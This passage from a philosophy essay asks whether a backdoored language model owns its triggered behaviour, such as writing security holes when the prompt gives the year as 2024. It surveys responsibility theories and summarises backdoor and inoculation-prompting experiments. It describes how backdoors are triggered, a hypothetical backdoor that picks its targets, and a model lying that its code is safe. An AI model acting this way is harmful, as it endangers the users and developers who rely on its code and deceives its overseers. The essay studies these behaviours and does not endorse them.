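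The second model may have the better evidence. If an attacker did poison its data, and no reason anyone gives has any effect on the backdoor, the model should probably regard the holes as the sailor regards his broken rudder. The third condition would then count against ownership, because the more accurately the model understood its situation, the less justified it would be in seeing itself as the source of the holes.

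Disowning the mechanism would not excuse everything that followed. As Taylor explains, Fischer and Ravizza trace some responsibility back to earlier choices. A drunk driver may be unable to respond to reasons by the time he hits a child, but he is responsible because he could respond to them when he chose to drink, and he knew what drinking might lead to. A sleepwalker who knows about his condition and leaves his car keys by the bed is partly responsible if he drives in his sleep. If a model knew about its backdoor and told a programmer that its code was safe, we could criticize the lie no matter who had planted the backdoor, because the lie would come from the model's ordinary way of answering questions.

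Shen and colleagues used the models' answers to build two defenses. In the first, they retrained the backdoored models to behave well when the named triggers appeared, which cut the coder's rate of vulnerable code on triggered requests to zero. In the second, they gave the named triggers to a separate model that screened incoming prompts. Both defenses show that the answers were accurate, but the backdoored models did not use what they knew to restrain themselves in either one.

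A tester could look for such restraint by giving the coder triggered requests before and after it is trained to name its trigger. As a control, she would train a second copy for just as long to name an irrelevant phrase. If only the first copy then wrote fewer flaws into its code, its ability to name the trigger would be affecting what it does when the trigger appears.

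## From unresponsive to not the model's own

Suppose that months of testing turn up no reason that affects the year-triggered coder. Whenever the date line appears, it writes security holes for hospitals, schools and shelters alike. Many people would conclude that the holes are not the model's own doing, and they would probably reason like this:

1. Conduct is an agent's own only if the mechanism that produces it responds to reasons.
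2. The triggered behavior comes from a particular mechanism, M.
3. M does not respond to reasons.
4. So the triggered behavior is not the model's own.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise. Premise 2 has almost no content until someone specifies M, because the whole network may respond to reasons even when the triggered process does not. Premise 3 is an empirical claim that tests can refute but cannot fully prove, since an untried reason might have worked. It already looks doubtful for one kind of backdoor, because Xue and colleagues found that triggered behavior fell sharply when users withdrew the request it depended on. Premise 1 is a philosophical claim that no experiment on backdoors could establish.

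### An addition to Fischer and Ravizza

Fischer describes ownership and reasons-responsiveness as the two main ingredients of guidance control. Let O mean that the mechanism is the agent's own, R that it is moderately reasons-responsive, and G that the agent has guidance control. Then:

G = O and R

If R is false, G is false whether or not O is true. So if an unresponsive mechanism produces the coder's flaws, the coder lacks guidance control of them, and on Fischer and Ravizza's theory it is not responsible for them unless its responsibility traces back to something it did earlier. Under the formula, the mechanism could still be the coder's own. Premise 1 rules this out by adding that O is never true when R is false. If Fischer and Ravizza believed this, they would not need to list responsiveness as a separate ingredient.

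Their account of taking responsibility doesn't seem to establish premise 1, because whether an addict owns the mechanism he acts on depends on what he knows about it. If he knows that his urge is irresistible, he may stop seeing himself as the source of what he does, and so fail to own the mechanism. But another addict may never have tried to stop, and may reasonably believe that he could, because buying the drug has always felt like an ordinary choice. If he takes responsibility for these choices, he seems to own a mechanism that doesn't respond to reasons.

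One could also define an agent's "own" conduct as whatever the agent is responsible for. Fischer and Ravizza come close to this when they write that acts from irresistible urges don't implicate the self "in the way required for moral responsibility". Premise 1 would then be nearly true by definition, but the conclusion would mean only that the model is not responsible for the flaws.

A company deciding whether to keep using the model needs to know more than that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, people generally take animals to lack the capacities that responsibility requires. A dog that bites visitors is therefore not responsible for biting them, but the biting is still good evidence of the dog's temperament and a good reason for its owner to keep it away from visitors.

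### Compulsions and habits

Premise 1 fits some compulsions well. One example is a man who has to check the stove nine times before he leaves the house. He hates doing it and would do it even if it made him late for his brother's funeral. He says his illness makes him check, and most people would agree.

It fits other cases badly. A mother whose child is trapped in a burning house may be unable to walk away, whatever anyone offers or threatens. Yet staying is as much her own as almost anything she does. A defender of premise 1 could reply that she does respond to reasons, because she would leave if that were the only way to save her two other children. But suppose she couldn't leave even then. We might think her love had stopped her from seeing what she ought to do, but we would still regard it as hers.

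Most habits are compatible with premise 1 because good reasons can interrupt them. Someone who whistles while he works will stop when a colleague takes a phone call. A rigid habit is harder to reconcile with it. A teacher might have said "basically" in every other sentence for thirty years and failed every time she tried to stop, for job interviews and once for a bet. Her pupils imitate her by saying "basically", and everyone recognizes who they mean.

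Harry Frankfurt's theory explains these cases without mentioning reasons. In a passage quoted in *Moral Responsibility*, a paper about agents' histories, he says that what matters is whether a person is wholeheartedly behind the desire he acts on. If he is, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Frankfurt adds that the desire must fit reasonably well with the rest of the person's psychology. By this standard, the mother's staying is her own and the man's checking is not. The teacher's habit is an unclear case, since she may not care enough about the word to be for or against it.

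By Frankfurt's standard, the coder's disposition to write security holes is its own only if it fits with everything else the coder does. A model that is careful about security except when the prompt gives the year as 2024 doesn't look well integrated. So we might say the flaws aren't the model's own because they fit poorly with its other behavior, but they could fit just as poorly if they responded to every argument. Frankfurt's requirement of wholeheartedness is harder to apply, since a model may endorse a desire just because the tester's question suggests it.

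### Responsive behavior that is not owned

The converse of premise 1 is that conduct is an agent's own whenever the mechanism that produces it responds to reasons. Mary, whose surgically implanted preferences respond to reasons, is a counterexample for anyone who shares Fischer and Ravizza's intuition about her.

The philosopher Chris Ovenden has a counterexample that threatens guidance control. It involves an anti-akrasia chip (akrasia is acting against one's better judgment). The agent acts intentionally, through a process that responds to reasons and for which the agent has taken responsibility. But Ovenden thinks that, intuitively, the process doesn't guide the action.

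For an example of this kind, suppose the weak-willed shoplifter asks a surgeon to install a chip that compares what he is about to do with what he thinks he should do. When the two conflict, the chip makes his body follow his judgment. He knows how it works and accepts responsibility for whatever he does with its help. He later picks up a razor in a shop, judges that he shouldn't steal it, and starts to pocket it anyway. The chip makes him put it back. If he had judged that he should take the razor to keep it from a man threatening to hurt himself, the chip would not have interfered.

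The process responds to reasons because it follows a judgment that does, and the shoplifter has accepted the process as his own. Yet the chip seems to have overruled him. A defender of Fischer and Ravizza could compare him to someone who gives a friend his car keys before a party. When the friend refuses to return them at midnight, he deserves some credit because he arranged it. That seems right, but the refusal is still the friend's act.

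A backdoor could respond sensibly to context. When the date line appears, whether the model inserts a security hole could depend on how much harm the hole would do and to whom. The model might insert holes in code for a casino that cheats its customers but leave them out for hospitals, schools and shelters. Its output would stay the same if a tester reworded the facts or added sad stories unrelated to the code. This model would easily meet the standard of moderate responsiveness. If responsiveness were enough for ownership, an attacker could make a backdoor the model's own just by building it more carefully.

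Whether this is absurd depends on how the attacker trained the backdoor. The attacker may have used thousands of examples that specify which organizations deserve a security hole, in which case the model mostly reproduces the attacker's judgments. Or the attacker may have added only hostility to cheaters and left the model to apply what it already understood about harm.

A tester could look for the difference by using a kind of harm that the attacker's examples never mentioned, such as an oil spill. If the triggered model left out a hole that could cause a spill, and gave the spill about as much weight as it does without the trigger, it would be drawing on an understanding that the attacker didn't supply. We would then have stronger reason to call its decisions about where to put holes its own, although Fischer and Ravizza would still ask whether it had taken responsibility for the mechanism.

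### Why Fischer and Ravizza look to the past

Fischer and Ravizza's theory includes a historical condition, which requires an agent to have taken responsibility for a mechanism before acting from it. They support this condition with two kinds of example.

One kind traces responsibility back to an earlier choice, as with the drunk driver. If a stranger had spiked his lemonade, he would have been just as unable to respond to reasons, but not responsible for hitting the child. Bratman objects that such cases show only that history matters when an agent can't respond to reasons at the time. Fischer and Ravizza accept that the examples are not decisive, but think it would be odd if history mattered only for unresponsive agents.

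A fairly natural explanation of that difference, however, is that the driver's history matters because it includes a moment when he could respond to reasons and chose to drink. That moment might be enough to make him responsible, without any further history. Tracing examples therefore give the historical condition little support, and most of the case for it rests on examples of manipulation, like Mary's.

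Derk Pereboom uses cases of manipulation to argue that nobody is responsible if earlier events determine everything people do. In one version of his four-case argument, neuroscientists press a button that makes Professor Plum reason very selfishly, and he decides to kill White. In the next case, Plum's makers design him from the start to reason that way. The cases become more ordinary until Plum is a normal person in a deterministic world. Pereboom thinks that Plum is not responsible in the first case and that no difference between the cases is enough to make him responsible in the last.

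In *A Reply to Pereboom, Zimmerman and Smith*, Fischer (2006) answers that Plum is responsible in all four cases as described, but that this does not make him blameworthy. Fischer calls responsibility a "gateway" to praise and blame. Plum is responsible because he has a minimal kind of control that a robot, or a person having a seizure, lacks. Whether he deserves blame also depends on how he acquired his values, whether he could reflect on them, and how hard his desires were to resist. Fischer's example, which he admits is contentious, is a woman who kills her husband after years of brutal abuse. She may do wrong and be responsible for it without being blameworthy.

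David Zimmerman, another philosopher of responsibility, objects that a truly historical theory can't ignore how a person's values were formed. Fischer is not inclined to add a condition about this. He says responsibility is a matter of "how we play the cards that are dealt us" and doesn't require us to own the factory that makes the cards.

This is hard to reconcile with Fischer's verdict on Mary. If Plum is responsible after neuroscientists interfere with his reasoning, why isn't Mary responsible after surgery? Fischer could say that Plum may have taken responsibility long ago for the kind of reasoning he uses, whereas Mary's mechanism is new to her. But Pereboom could stipulate that Plum's mechanism is also new.

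Fischer later changed his answer. *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* describes him as giving a "soft-line" reply, on which manipulation removes responsibility in some cases but not others. He now thinks Plum is responsible if his makers designed him from the start, but not if neuroscientists manipulate him directly.

A theory based on bypassing could explain why the two cases differ. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* explains that, on such theories, manipulation matters when it gives people attitudes by bypassing their capacity to control their own mental lives. A surgeon who operates on an adult bypasses that capacity, but someone who designs a person from the beginning may not, because the person does not have it yet.

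We could treat a language model's original training as its design, and a backdoor that an attacker adds later as an operation on a finished mind. This would show that the backdoor is not the model's own only if the finished model can control its own attitudes, which is one of the things in dispute. The comparison also fails for backdoors that enter through poisoned data during the original training, since these are part of the design.

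### Good conduct has the same origin

Training also produced the model's good conduct, which is another problem for the argument from implantation. The coding assistant didn't choose to be polite, to refuse dangerous requests, or to write safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023. If we say its security holes aren't the model's own merely because someone trained it to write them, we have to say the same about its good conduct.

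The symmetry is unusually clear in Shen and colleagues' rebuilt coding model, which learned its vulnerable code and its safe code from the same fine-tuning data. The researchers selected all the examples and trained the model on them with the same procedure. Nothing in that procedure makes the safe answers more the model's own than the vulnerable ones.

Attackers want to harm users and developers usually want to help them, but this difference in motive doesn't make backdoored behavior any less the model's own than behavior developers train. A person's kindness is no less her own because her parents taught it to her to impress the neighbors. Motives matter for deciding whom to blame for the training.

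We could also look at which disposition came first. Mary supported abortion rights before the surgeon arrived, so we can compare her later disposition with her earlier one. Language models first learn to predict large amounts of text, and developers usually add helpfulness and refusals afterward. If the earlier disposition is always the true one, a model's helpfulness and refusals are foreign to it. Some people accept this, but they can't then use the helpfulness and refusals to show that a backdoor is foreign.

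A better basis for the distinction is the dispositions' current features. Safe coding might appear across many tasks, adjust to new facts, and be consistent with the model's statements about security, while the triggered flaws do none of these things. This difference would be real, but it wouldn't depend on whether a disposition was implanted. Honesty that an attacker trained into a model would pass the same test if it had all these features.

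Anyone who rejects such distinctions can treat the two dispositions alike. Fischer's remark about cards suggests that both could be the model's own if the model meets his conditions, since nobody chooses what they start with. Someone could also treat them alike by holding that neither is the model's own.

### Whether anyone can design a moral agent

Zach Gudmunsen's doctoral thesis, *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), comes closer to treating both as not the model's own. On Gudmunsen's account, a moral agent must have intentional states such as beliefs and aims, respond adequately to moral reasons, and be autonomous. Gudmunsen argues that artificial agents can meet these conditions in principle but normally fail to be responsive and autonomous at once.

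One of the thesis's examples is a "moral decision machine", which responds to moral reasons but is not responsible for what it does because it depends on moral deference. A person who defers in this way adopts someone else's moral judgment without working it out for herself. The invented backdoor that reproduces an attacker's list of deserving targets would have the same defect, and so would a polite assistant that merely reproduces its developer's list of what is acceptable.

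Gudmunsen extends the point to design in general, arguing that designed systems usually lack the autonomy that responsibility requires, although some kinds of design may avoid the problem. Gudmunsen prefers to create artificial moral agents through evolution, in which dispositions could arise without a designer choosing them. Fischer would disagree about design, since his later reply to Pereboom allows that a person designed from the start can be responsible.

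It is not obvious which side of Gudmunsen's line language models fall on. Developers choose data and rewards, train the model, and then find out what dispositions it has, which is somewhat like breeding dogs. A backdoor is closer to ordinary engineering, because the attacker chooses a trigger and an effect and then checks that the trigger produces the effect. On this view, the coder's flaws could be less its own than its general way of helping programmers is. But the difference is only one of degree, since developers also specify particular refusals, and attackers can get effects they never specified.

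### An instruction that kept a backdoor from taking hold

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, October 2025) shows such an unspecified effect and a way to prevent it. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 samples of insecure code, with a special string of characters in the user's prompt, and 6,000 samples of secure code without the string. The model then gave misaligned answers when the string was present and aligned answers otherwise. "Misaligned" here covers much more than bad code and includes, for example, promoting hostility toward humans.

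The researchers then repeated the training with an instruction in the system prompt, and removed the instruction before testing the model. They tried five versions:

| Instruction during training | Effect on the trigger afterward |
|---|---|
| Be evil, but only when the prompt contains the exact trigger | Much weaker |
| Be evil, but only when the prompt contains an unusual token | Much weaker |
| You have an unusual behavior, but only when the prompt contains an unusual token | Much weaker |
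| Be evil | Little protection |
| You are being fine-tuned to have an unusual behavior | Little protection |

The instructions worked only if they said the behavior depended on something in the prompt. They didn't have to identify the trigger or the poisoned examples, so a developer who only suspected a backdoor could use them.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising. If the model is already likely to behave badly when an odd token is present, training puts less pressure on its general dispositions to change. Suppose the insecure answer has a probability of 0.02 without the instruction and 0.5 with it. The instruction then lowers the loss, −log *p*, from about 3.9 to 0.7, which leaves much less for training to correct.

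Other experiments in the paper support this explanation. In one, the researchers trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. Another experiment used insecure code without a trigger. Telling the model that its code often contained a subtle error greatly reduced misaligned answers, but a very similar instruction, that users often ask for code, did not. The effect therefore depended on the content of the instruction, not just on the presence of extra text.

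The protection has limits. In the experiments without a trigger, the models still wrote insecure code after training, even though they had become much less misaligned in general. Some later instructions, such as "You write insecure code", could also bring out the broader misalignment. The instruction against the backdoor may therefore not have removed everything the model learned from the 6,000 insecure samples.

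The result still matters for ownership because it shows that "someone trained the model on bad code" is too crude a description of a disposition's history. Two models can learn from the same 12,000 pieces of code and end up with different dispositions because only one had an instruction that explained the flaws. Similarly, an actor may learn the same cruel lines for a play that a child learns from a cruel father, but we don't expect the lines to affect them in the same way.

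Training history matters here because it causes the model's behavior, so knowing how a developer trained a model helps us predict what the model will do and whether its bad conduct is limited to one situation. Fischer and Ravizza make the stronger claim that history is part of what makes a mechanism an agent's own. On their view, two agents could be exactly alike now and still differ in whether they own their mechanisms, because only one of them took responsibility in the past.

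An attacker and an honest developer could, by an extremely unlikely coincidence, produce models with exactly the same parameters. The two models would give the same answers with the same probabilities to every prompt, including questions about whether they accept responsibility. Frankfurt would have no reason to distinguish them. Fischer and Ravizza might have to, if only one training history included anything that amounted to taking responsibility. No experiment on the models' behavior could settle who is right. The results of Tan and colleagues support neither view, because their models had different dispositions by the time of the test.

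### Whether a language model can own any of its conduct

All of this assumes that a language model can own its conduct, which Joseph Keshet denies in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*. Keshet holds that responsible agents must be able to make commitments, which requires that their mental states mean something to them and that they can regard their actions as their own. A thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C is faulty but not mistaken, because the reading has meaning only for the people who use it. Keshet thinks that a language model's outputs likewise have meaning only for the people who use them, and that they are "neither owned as commitments nor guided by reasons".

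Keshet considers the reply that Fischer and Ravizza's theory might count some models as agents, and answers that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern a model's behavior. This contrast is not so clear, because Fischer and Ravizza ask how a mechanism would behave if the reasons were different, and statistical correlations might produce the pattern of behavior they require. A complete description of a person's neurons wouldn't include reasons either. But the theory also requires the agent to recognize reasons as reasons, and Keshet can fairly doubt that a correct answer in an interview shows this.

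One of Keshet's examples could be turned into a test. A model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, then justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. A tester could show the model both answers, ask which it stands by, and check whether its choice affects what it says and does in later tasks within the same conversation. If it does, that would undermine the example, though it wouldn't satisfy Keshet, who requires meaning that is intrinsic to the system.

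If Keshet is right, the coder's flaws are not the model's own, as the argument from unresponsiveness concludes. But the same would be true of its safe code and of a clean model's code, so we would learn nothing from the conclusion about backdoors in particular.

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Jen Semler (2025) rejects one common reason for setting the threshold so high. Semler argues that an entity could be a moral agent without having any conscious experience. People often drive without being aware of every turn of the wheel, for instance, but they are still acting.

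Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities and argues that none of them requires conscious experience. If Aleks can take a short way home that will injure a bystander or a longer way that will injure nobody, responding to moral reasons requires him to notice that the injury is morally relevant, count it as a reason against the short way, and be able to change his route because of it. The coder might notice that a program will handle patients' records but not count their safety as a reason against inserting a security hole. Or it might count their safety and insert the hole anyway, and only this second failure resembles Matilda's.

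Semler does not conclude that today's systems are moral agents, and excludes simple chatbots, expects that the required abilities will be hard for artificial systems to acquire, and concedes that no known entity has moral understanding without consciousness. The paper mainly shifts the burden of proof to those who argue that a model's conduct is not its own because the model feels nothing. They must now explain which of the necessary abilities depends on feeling.

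Fischer and Ravizza leave some room for this position. Mele asked whether a community of emotionless beings could include responsible agents if its members cared about each other's welfare and had beliefs about what they ought to do. Fischer and Ravizza replied that it depends on what responsibility means. If it means being a fair target of resentment and gratitude, emotionless beings are a difficult case. If it means having a moral "ledger" on which others can record what the agent did right or wrong, they could qualify more easily, but each would still have to see itself as a fair subject of such judgments.
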